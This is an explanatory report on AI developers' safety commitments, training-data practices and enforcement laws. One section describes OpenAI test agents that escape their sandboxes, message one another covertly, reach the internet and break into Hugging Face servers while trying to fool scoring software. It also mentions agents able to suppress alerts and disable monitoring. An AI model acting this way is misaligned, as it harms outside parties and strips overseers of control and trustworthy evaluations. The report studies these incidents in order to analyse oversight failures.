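Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every risk the commitments listed. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces.

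A score of zero means the researchers found no public proof that a company kept a commitment, so the company may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, and companies have good reasons to keep some security details private. Some signatories develop few models of their own, so they had few model weights to protect.

The scores can also be too generous, because a company could earn a point with a modest step. OpenAI received the point for advancing safety research. In mid-2023 it had pledged a fifth of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on preventing AI from disempowering or wiping out humanity. The *New Yorker* later reported that the team got only about 1–2%, according to Tech Brew. If that is right, OpenAI delivered at most about a tenth of what it had pledged, and a yes-or-no question about safety research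 would not reveal the shortfall.

The top six companies averaged 74% and the rest 41%. If racing made companies neglect their promises, those racing hardest should have scored worst. The scores are only weak evidence against the competition hypothesis, however, because large developers have more staff to document what they do and attract more scrutiny when they don't. Scores from a single date also cannot show whether OpenAI or Google would have done better with fewer rivals.

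### Missing frameworks and disputed releases

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set in advance. By November 2025, eight of the 20 had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included the Chinese companies MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.ai.

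These are clearer failures than a low score from Wang and colleagues, because the companies had specifically promised to publish. They are also hard to attribute to competitive pressure, since writing a framework takes little time compared with testing a model, and some of the eight were not close to the frontier. The lack of any penalty for not publishing explains the failures at least as well.

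xAI did publish, but late. It released a draft made up largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher wrote for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks how AI companies change and break their safety policies, and described three releases that appeared to conflict with the developer's own framework.

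xAI's August framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher responds that losing control of a model may be more dangerous when it can act by itself, as coding models often do. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

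In February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers from the timing that Deep Think had been running on this new model since the update, which would mean people used the model for seven days before Google published a report on it.

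OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, also from February 2026, was the first model the company rated "High" in cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI disputes this, saying that it intended those safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously for long periods, and that it was clarifying ambiguous wording in its framework (Nolan, 2026). Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, found the wording clear. OpenAI also admitted that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, so even on its own reading it could not reliably tell when the safeguards were required.

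The xAI case is the easiest to judge because the framework contained a number. In the other two cases, the company interpreted its own rule, and no independent body could overrule it before the release. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and rates developers' voluntary commitments the weakest in design, though the ratings are one person's judgement. Gallagher's cases come from an organisation that looks for violations, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of releases break a commitment.

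### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It had switched off safeguards that its public products use, because they would have hidden what the models could do, and relied on isolation instead. Each agent (a model working through a task on its own) ran in a "sandbox", an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with the internet or one another, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software.

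The agents found flaws in that service, used it to exchange messages and got onto the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. In its longer technical report, OpenAI adds that they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the scoring software. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, but OpenAI had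 not included the check they were trying to defeat.

OpenAI was running the kind of test that safety norms require, but it failed to contain and monitor the test properly. The company already used software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. This software covered many training runs and most of OpenAI's internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version of the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

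Staff had also seen several warning signs:

| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | Suspicious activity on the internal network, which they traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
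| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken control of the software service | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity involving the service's credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

The agents regained internet access on 8 July, one day after testing resumed. OpenAI accepts that it should have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

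California sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face hack was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

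The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI found out. California says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found out from an internal alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed a break-in. In both versions, OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was under way.

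METR's report cannot settle the allegation about culture. OpenAI set the period for the review, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the published version. The review did not cover the company's own investigation or its planned remedies.

### How pressure becomes a decision

A rival's launch leads a company to break a safety commitment only if someone inside the company approves a shorter test, overlooks a warning or reads a rule loosely. If a safety team needs four weeks to test a model that is due to launch in two, it can ask for a delay or drop some of the tests. It can drop tests without anyone openly deciding that safety matters less.

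David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in 2026 and criticised the company in *The Atlantic* that October. He thinks OpenAI moves from launch to launch too fast to take enough care, and he blames its culture more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also objects to releasing models and fixing problems as they appear, which he says "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson saw the launches from inside, so his account of their pace deserves weight, but that pace could be due to investors or the company's own ambitions as well as to rivals.

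Whether a safety team can get a delay it asks for depends on who has the final say. Of the 16 companies Wang and colleagues studied, only Google and Inflection had published enough to show that they empowered their trust and safety teams. Volkswagen's supervisors overruled engineers who objected, and OpenAI's executives dismissed internal warnings, according to the *New York Times*.

OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, on-call staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule makes pausing the default, so a busy or uncertain responder is more likely to err towards caution. But the rule works only if the alarm goes off. According to Boone, California's attorney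 general notes that OpenAI reported in October that it had found internal agents that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

Pressure can also affect how staff interpret evidence. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But when test results are ambiguous, staff may be able to conclude honestly either that a system has a relevant capability or that it lacks it, and the second conclusion lets the company stay on schedule.

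The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets, and the design did not allow for such damage. The shuttles returned safely, and engineers and managers gradually began treating the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, people thought they were following the rules and were not weighing a penalty against a gain, but each exception changed what they regarded as normal. A larger fine may do little to prevent this, because people who don't think they are breaking a rule don't expect to be punished.

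The weeks before the Hugging Face attack partly fit this pattern. Agents misused the software service in May and June without doing obvious harm, and testing continued. But normalisation requires people to see a problem repeatedly and get used to it. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, which suggests the warnings never reached them. Poor communication is a simpler explanation, and the company's new escalation rules are a sensible response to it. If staff had come to accept agents breaking out of their limits as routine in testing, better escalation would help less, because they would not see anything worth reporting.

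Normalisation also becomes easier when the people who object leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and only about 16 remained. He described people "individually giving up". Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI has also changed the head of its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, more than once. A new head may not know why a predecessor refused to allow an exception.

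In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he argued that researchers see the dangers clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger believes the company is "trying its best" but does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

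Coxon's account is the most direct testimony here that competition affects decisions. He says his colleagues justify continuing to themselves by pointing to rivals. But his account is about the decision to build such systems at all, and it does not show that a rival caused any particular breach. Hubinger shares much of Coxon's worry but stayed, so resignations alone are a poor measure of how many employees object.

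### How to tell whether competition was the cause

If competition causes lapses, they should be more common when a rival has just released a model or is about to. Wang and colleagues scored companies at one date, so their results cannot show this pattern. Gallagher collected apparent failures without comparing them with releases that went well.

Two of Gallagher's cases, GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think, date from February 2026, the same month Anthropic rewrote its policy. These events may look like a cluster because Gallagher was writing soon afterwards and drew largely on recent cases.

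Frequent releases make the timing hard to interpret. Suppose a developer publishes six late safety reports, all for models it launched within two weeks of a rival's release. If half of its launches normally fall that close to a rival's, the probability that all six would do so by chance is about 1.6%. If 90% do, the probability is 53%, and the pattern provides almost no evidence.

A better test would be for researchers to examine cases where a rival launched unexpectedly after a developer had set its testing schedule. If that developer then shortened its testing, while developers in less direct competition kept to their schedules, competition would be the most likely cause. Researchers would need the original schedules, which companies rarely publish.

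It is also difficult to tell whether competition contributed to the Hugging Face attack because Anthropic and Meta have said that their models hacked real systems during testing too, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This supports OpenAI's argument that the whole industry faces the same technical problem. But the three companies compete with each other, so haste could have weakened their precautions in similar ways. Competition did not stop OpenAI from slowing down after the attack. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, which the company said had significantly delayed its research.

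Internal records would be stronger evidence than timing, as they were in Volkswagen's case. California's lawsuit could uncover similar records from OpenAI, such as messages showing why testing resumed on 7 July and whether anyone mentioned a competitor.

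## Norms on training data

Lawsuits over training data have exposed internal records of a kind still missing for safety tests. Some show Meta employees discussing rivals while the company decided whether to use pirated books. The lawsuits also led to a $1.5 billion settlement, so we can ask whether a large penalty changed what developers do.

### How a rival's data raises the cost of restraint

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* that many developers work on the principle that more training data makes a better model. Unlike computer chips, a web page or a pirated book costs almost nothing to copy, so developers can get ahead cheaply by ignoring the owner's wishes.

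Suppose a developer wants seven million books. It can download pirated copies immediately, or spend a year buying and scanning used copies at $30 each, for a total of $210 million. If no rival has the books, the delay does little harm. But if a rival has already downloaded them, the careful developer may have the worse model for a year and lose, say, $500 million in sales. The rival's download would then have raised the cost of respecting copyright from $210 million to $710 million.

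### What robots.txt can and cannot do

A website owner puts the robots.txt file at the site's main address. Each entry names a crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, and lists the parts of the site it may or may not visit. To keep a site out of OpenAI's training data, for example, the owner names GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and disallows every page. A crawler that follows the protocol reads the file first and skips the disallowed pages.

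A robots.txt file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it, because the site will send its pages to any program that requests them. *terms.txt* (2026) points out that the file also cannot state a price or check that a program calling itself GPTBot is GPTBot. Kim and colleagues describe the protocol as not legally binding, though *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites research arguing that violations may have legal consequences.

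Website owners have used the file much more since ChatGPT appeared. According to *terms.txt*, restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the text in widely used training collections in April 2023. A year later they covered more than 5% of it, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. In November 2026, 16.8% of the leading websites whose files could be read blocked GPTBot, according to AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026). Only 6.7% blocked the crawler OpenAI uses for search, which can bring sites visitors.

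Many people whose work is online have no such choice. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu and Savage, 2024) surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for tools like robots.txt. But many of the artists didn't know how to use these tools or had no control over the robots.txt file on the site that hosted their work.

### Whether crawlers obey

In early 2025, Kim and colleagues tested whether crawlers complied with robots.txt on a busy website run by their university, Duke. They made the file stricter every two weeks and measured what share of each crawler's requests followed the rules.

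| Crawler | Company promises to obey | Compliance when allowed into one section | Compliance when banned entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 0% | 3% |

On one university's site, OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot, stayed out completely when the robots.txt file banned them, but Bytespider ignored almost every restriction. Some apparent violations may come from other programs using a well-known crawler's name. One site is also a small sample, and GPTBot and ClaudeBot visited it much less often than the busiest crawlers did.

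Commercial measurements of how often AI bots comply with robots.txt disagree widely. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that the share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt rose from 3.3% to 13.26% by the second quarter of 2025. By the fourth quarter the figure was 30%, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. Yet Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which covers more than 5,000 sites, reports that bots follow the rules 98.5% of the time.

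Known Agents includes bots of every kind, while TollBit counts only AI bots and treats any request for a forbidden page as a violation, regardless of what the bot's operator has promised. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the subject. TollBit helps publishers charge AI bots, and Known Agents offers automatic robots.txt files, which are more valuable if bots obey them.

Many of the violations TollBit counted came from programs that fetch a page when someone asks a chatbot a question, not from training crawlers. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User was the worst offender in late 2025, sending 42% of its requests to sites that had blocked it. Until December 2025, OpenAI's instructions to website owners listed this program among those that robots.txt controlled, PPC Land reported. OpenAI now says the rules "may not apply" because a user starts the request. It still lets owners opt out of having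 their pages used for training.

The change counts as a rewrite that weakens a norm, though OpenAI can argue that fetching a page on a user's behalf is more like ordinary browsing than crawling. Competition may have contributed, since an assistant that cannot open a page will give a worse answer than one that can. Perplexity takes the same position as OpenAI, and Google adopted a similar one in March 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). But Anthropic says all three of its bots respect robots.txt, so close competition with OpenAI has not forced it to do the same.

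### Pirated books at Anthropic and Meta

In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, mostly from Library Genesis (LibGen) and another "shadow library", a website that distributes copyrighted works without permission. Judge William Alsup wrote in June 2025 that the company could have bought books but preferred to avoid what Amodei had called a "legal/practice/business slog". For legal reasons, staff later became less keen to train on pirated books, but the company kept the files. In 2024 it began buying millions of dollars' worth of printed books, cutting off their bindings and scanning them. Amodei's phrase suggests he wanted to save time and trouble, which could matter more in a race, but he did not mention a rival in it.

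Meta's records mention other companies. In February 2023, a research engineer proposed buying e-books at retail prices and asking forgiveness later, instead of negotiating with publishers. He argued that many startups were probably already using pirated books, according to *Meta Employees Debated Using Copyrighted Books for AI Training, Court Documents Reveal*. The author Mary Cronk Farrell quotes a filing that linked LibGen to matching the best models on benchmarks. She adds that executives thought negotiating licences would take too long.

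A Meta memo said the AI team had approval to use LibGen after "escalation to MZ", meaning chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. The memo also warned that press coverage of "a dataset we know to be pirated" might weaken the company's negotiating position, Locus (2025) reported. According to Farrell, one email proposed not disclosing Meta's use of LibGen. The plaintiffs also said an employee had admitted removing copyright information from the files, which they called an attempt to hide infringement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say* (2025).

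In March 2024, a Meta product director wrote that leaders were considering "overriding" earlier decisions about which data to avoid, because the company's own data was not enough. "We need more data", she wrote, according to Kowatek's *Court filings show Meta staffers discussed using copyrighted content for AI training*.

These messages are stronger evidence of competitive pressure than the timing of model releases, because they show employees comparing Meta with other companies while discussing a possible breach. But authors suing Meta chose which messages to highlight. The engineer was also guessing about the startups, and his guess may have been an excuse for something Meta wanted to do anyway, since saving money would have been a sufficient motive even without rivals.

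### Consent to training on conversations

In August 2025, Anthropic told users of its consumer plans that it would train on their new chats and coding sessions unless they opted out. Previously, it had not used consumer conversations for training by default. The notice to existing users had a large "Accept" button and a smaller switch that allowed training and was already on. Anthropic would keep users' data for up to five years if they left the switch on, compared with 30 days if they turned it off.

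The default setting matters because many people never change it. If 20% of users would opt in to training on their data, 20% would opt out and the rest would keep the default, then an opt-in system collects data from 20% of users and an opt-out system from 80%. An opt-out system treats silence as consent, which is a weaker form of the norm that developers should ask first.

OpenAI already trained on consumer conversations unless users opted out, so Anthropic was giving up a restriction that its closest rival did not have. Competitive pressure could explain the decision, but no public record shows why Anthropic made it. The company said the data would improve its models and safeguards. Both companies continued to exclude business customers' data by default. Businesses can have lawyers read the terms and can take large contracts elsewhere, so competition may protect their data better than consumers'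 data.

Regulators can also slow such changes. In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train on the public posts of adults in the EU at the request of Ireland's data protection regulator. Meta went ahead in May 2025, after revising its notices and making it easier to object. Its European training data also includes people's questions to its AI assistant.

### Liability for copying and liability for training

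Developers in the United States rely on fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original. A developer may lawfully train on a book but still be liable for how it obtained its copy.

In June 2025, Judge Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, and that Anthropic could scan printed books it had bought. But he found that the company had no right to build a permanent library of pirated copies (JURIST, *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic*, 2026).

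Two days later, another California judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled that Meta's training on books downloaded from shadow libraries was fair use, because the authors suing Meta had not shown enough harm to the market for their work. He warned that such training would be illegal in many circumstances, since AI could flood the market with competing works. His ruling did not settle a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated files with others while downloading them. The Decoder reports that Meta had set its software to share as little as possible, but that some sharing still took place.

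Alsup's ruling led to the Anthropic settlement. In July 2026, a judge gave final approval to payments of about $3,000 per book, before costs and fees. Authors or publishers had claimed 91.3% of the 482,460 listed works, according to Silicon Canals. Anthropic is paying in four instalments, from October 2025 to September 2027. The agreement covers only past conduct and does not give Anthropic a licence for future training, according to AI Law Wiki's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC*.

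The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training ruled against the developer, though the product was a legal search engine and not a chatbot. ROSS Intelligence wanted to compete with Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes how a contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions, labelled by how well they answered it. The contractor based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a case. In September 2026, the Third Circuit held that the headnotes were protected by copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use, because ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose in a product meant to compete directly with Westlaw.

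| Conduct | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Buying and scanning books, then training Claude on them | Fair use |
| Keeping a permanent library of pirated books | Not fair use |
| Training Meta's Llama models on books from shadow libraries | Fair use on the evidence in that case |
| Training a competing search tool on Westlaw's headnotes | Not fair use |

Writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the decision threatens chatbot makers too. Authors Alliance (2026) contends in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* that the court misapplied copyright law and harmed fair use. Before the decision, Jahner (2026) noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that ROSS's AI wrote no new text and competed more directly with its source than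 a general chatbot does. The decision therefore makes it clearly risky to train a direct substitute for a source, but leaves the legal position of general chatbots uncertain. The combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft, which could help resolve that uncertainty, were still pending in November 2026.

### What developers and website owners changed

Authors' lawsuits against OpenAI and Meta in 2023 may have been enough to prompt Anthropic to start buying books in 2024. The settlement cannot explain the switch, which came before any ruling against the company.

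According to jitendra.co, the settlement required Anthropic to delete the two pirated collections and copies made from them within 30 days of the final judgment. But Claude stayed on the market, and a competitor that had followed the law from the start would not recover any business it lost in the meantime.

Licensing deals have become common too, but many began before the 2025 rulings. In late 2024, for example, HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 each to let an AI company train on selected nonfiction books for three years. Such deals give developers lawful training data but do not necessarily reduce what they take from others. Digiday reports that scraping kept growing despite licensing deals and attempts to block bots.

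Developers have become more open about training data in some cases and less open in others. In February 2023, Meta listed a collection of pirated books among the sources for its first Llama model, but that July it said only that Llama 2's data came from publicly available sources. OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's training data in March 2023, citing both competition and safety. The threat of lawsuits gives developers another reason for secrecy, because authors cannot sue over copying they don't know about.

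Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of older models have until August 2027. Under the official template, developers list the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most scraped content, and state whether they used data from their own users. They do not have to list individual works, so a novelist may be unable to tell whether a particular book was included. Developers must also have a policy for respecting copyright owners' machine-readable refusals, which gives some robots.txt restrictions legal weight in the EU.

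Website owners are also replacing requests with technical barriers. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, can block a bot before it reaches a customer's site. Since September 2026, its default setting for domains new to its service has been to block training bots on pages with advertisements. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker explain that a bot caught violating owners' stated preferences can lose its trusted status across more than 20% of web domains. This penalty can take effect much sooner than a court judgment, and it removes the access the developer wants.

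A bot that disguises itself as a human visitor may still get through, and Lee and Becker think competition gives newcomers a reason to use one. If an established search company uses one crawler for both search and training, website owners must accept both or risk becoming hard to find. A newcomer may then evade the rules to catch up. Blocking can also reduce a site's traffic. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton that found news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers through robots.txt.

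### Whether $1.5 billion was enough

The settlement was worth more than all of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, when the company agreed to it. A year later, Anthropic earned the value of the settlement in about eight days.

In the earlier example, buying and scanning seven million books would have cost $210 million. With a penalty of $1.5 billion, piracy is cheaper on average if the chance of punishment is below 14%. If a rival already has the books and abstaining costs $710 million, that threshold rises to 47%. It rises further to 69% if the penalty comes four years later and the developer discounts it by 10% a year. A developer in 2021 could easily have thought the chance of punishment was lower than that, since no AI company had yet paid a comparable sum over pirated books.

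Anthropic's settlement payment also resembles a licence fee. It was worth about $3,000 per title, compared with $5,000 for HarperCollins's offer, including the publisher's share. However, the HarperCollins licence allowed future training and the settlement did not. Divided among all seven million copies, the settlement comes to only $214 each, because it did not cover most of them.

But Anthropic could not have known the price in advance. The law allows up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so a trial could have cost more than $70 billion. A developer deciding today whether to use a shadow library has to consider that risk, and it can buy and scan books instead. If a used book costs $30 and piracy leads to a payment of $3,000, buying is cheaper whenever the chance of having to pay exceeds 1%, provided that speed doesn't matter. The settlement therefore deters future piracy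 more than it punished past piracy. It does not make developers pay for training on books they obtained lawfully.

Small companies may respond to the mere threat of a lawsuit. ROSS blamed the cost of its legal fight when it shut down in 2021, more than five years before the appeals court ruled.

### Eroded or disputed?

Developers can argue that nobody ever agreed to a norm against training on copyrighted work without permission. Judge William Alsup compared the authors' fear of competition from AI to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. On this view, a model learns general patterns from a work, much as a reader does, and copyright has never given authors control over that. Requiring a licence for every book could also be impractical and leave only the richest companies able to train models.

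Developers also point to public benefits. ROSS told the appeals court that its use had promoted scientific progress and improved access to justice, according to Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025). It later argued that fair use in training was "paramount" to national security, as Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reported. Strict website rules can harm the public too, because owners trying to stop commercial training may also block archives and academic researchers.

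These arguments are strongest for training itself, which Alsup and Chhabria both accepted as fair use in the cases before them, so the norm against training without permission is better described as disputed. They are much weaker as a defence of piracy. Anthropic could have bought the books it downloaded, and the benefits of its models did not depend on using stolen copies. Meta's staff called LibGen pirated and discussed hiding its use, which suggests they recognised the norm while breaking it. A company might also hide lawful conduct to avoid lawsuits, but that would not explain why Meta's own memo described the data as pirated.

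## Laws, fines and lawsuits against AI developers

People endangered by a skipped safety test usually have no legal claim until the harm happens, unlike authors whose books were pirated, so public officials have to enforce safety norms for them. California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed one, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026.

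### What California and New York require

California's law, usually called SB 53, holds developers to safety rules that they mostly write themselves. The full text, in State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must:

- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and follow it;
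- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and the part outsiders played in them;
- send the state regular summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months;
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance.

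A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The company can change its framework at any time but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Only the Attorney General can sue over a breach, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53's approach. It argues that AI changes so fast that officials risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. The law therefore lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while the state checks their claims.

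But the state has few ways of checking. It can compare a company's published reports with its framework and read what the company sends in. It may also hear from employees, since SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger. But the law does not provide for inspections. LawAI, a legal research group, points out in recommended amendments published alongside its *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that SB 53 does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, to require a technical investigation. A developer can also limit what the state learns by assessing its internal risks less thoroughly.

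New York's RAISE Act copies much of this, including the definition of a large developer and most of the definition of a critical safety incident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the main differences. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules. The office might therefore demand better information without a new statute.

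New York's maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original law, signed in December 2025, allowed $10 million and $30 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the final amendment, signed in March 2026, brought the penalties closer to California's. Firms may also doubt that the state laws will last. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the Trump administration wants a single federal law instead of different rules in each state.

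### What the European Commission can do

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Gao (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order the developer to fix a problem or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release.

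The AI Office can learn of breaches through public complaints, complaints from businesses that build on a model, and a confidential whistleblower channel. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That could be enough to examine a few frontier developers closely, but probably not every important update they release.

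European law also has a gap in incident reporting. As LawAI explains, legislators wrote the definition of a "serious incident" for finished AI systems and never adapted it to the models inside them. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. It may not cover a cyberattack that causes no physical damage. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind the courts.

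OpenAI reported the July attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office, but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain the difference. Publicity could also explain it, since Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack.

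### How likely a fine would have to be

Suppose Anthropic could release a new model a week early by skipping an assessment that the law requires. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the new model raised that week's revenue by 5%, the early release would be worth about $65 million, ignoring the extra computing costs. The 5% is an assumption, and the gain could be much larger if early customers stayed, or close to zero if they would have waited for the later release.

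The breach pays if $65 million exceeds the fine multiplied by the probability of punishment. The table assumes that any authority punishing Anthropic imposes the maximum fine immediately.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Time Anthropic takes to earn it | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1m | 8 minutes | none: the breach always pays |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1m | 8 minutes | none: the breach always pays |
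| RAISE Act, later violation | $3m | 23 minutes | none: the breach always pays |
| EU, on annual turnover of $5.6bn | $168m | 22 hours | 39% |
| EU, on annual turnover of $68bn | $2.04bn | 11 days | 3% |

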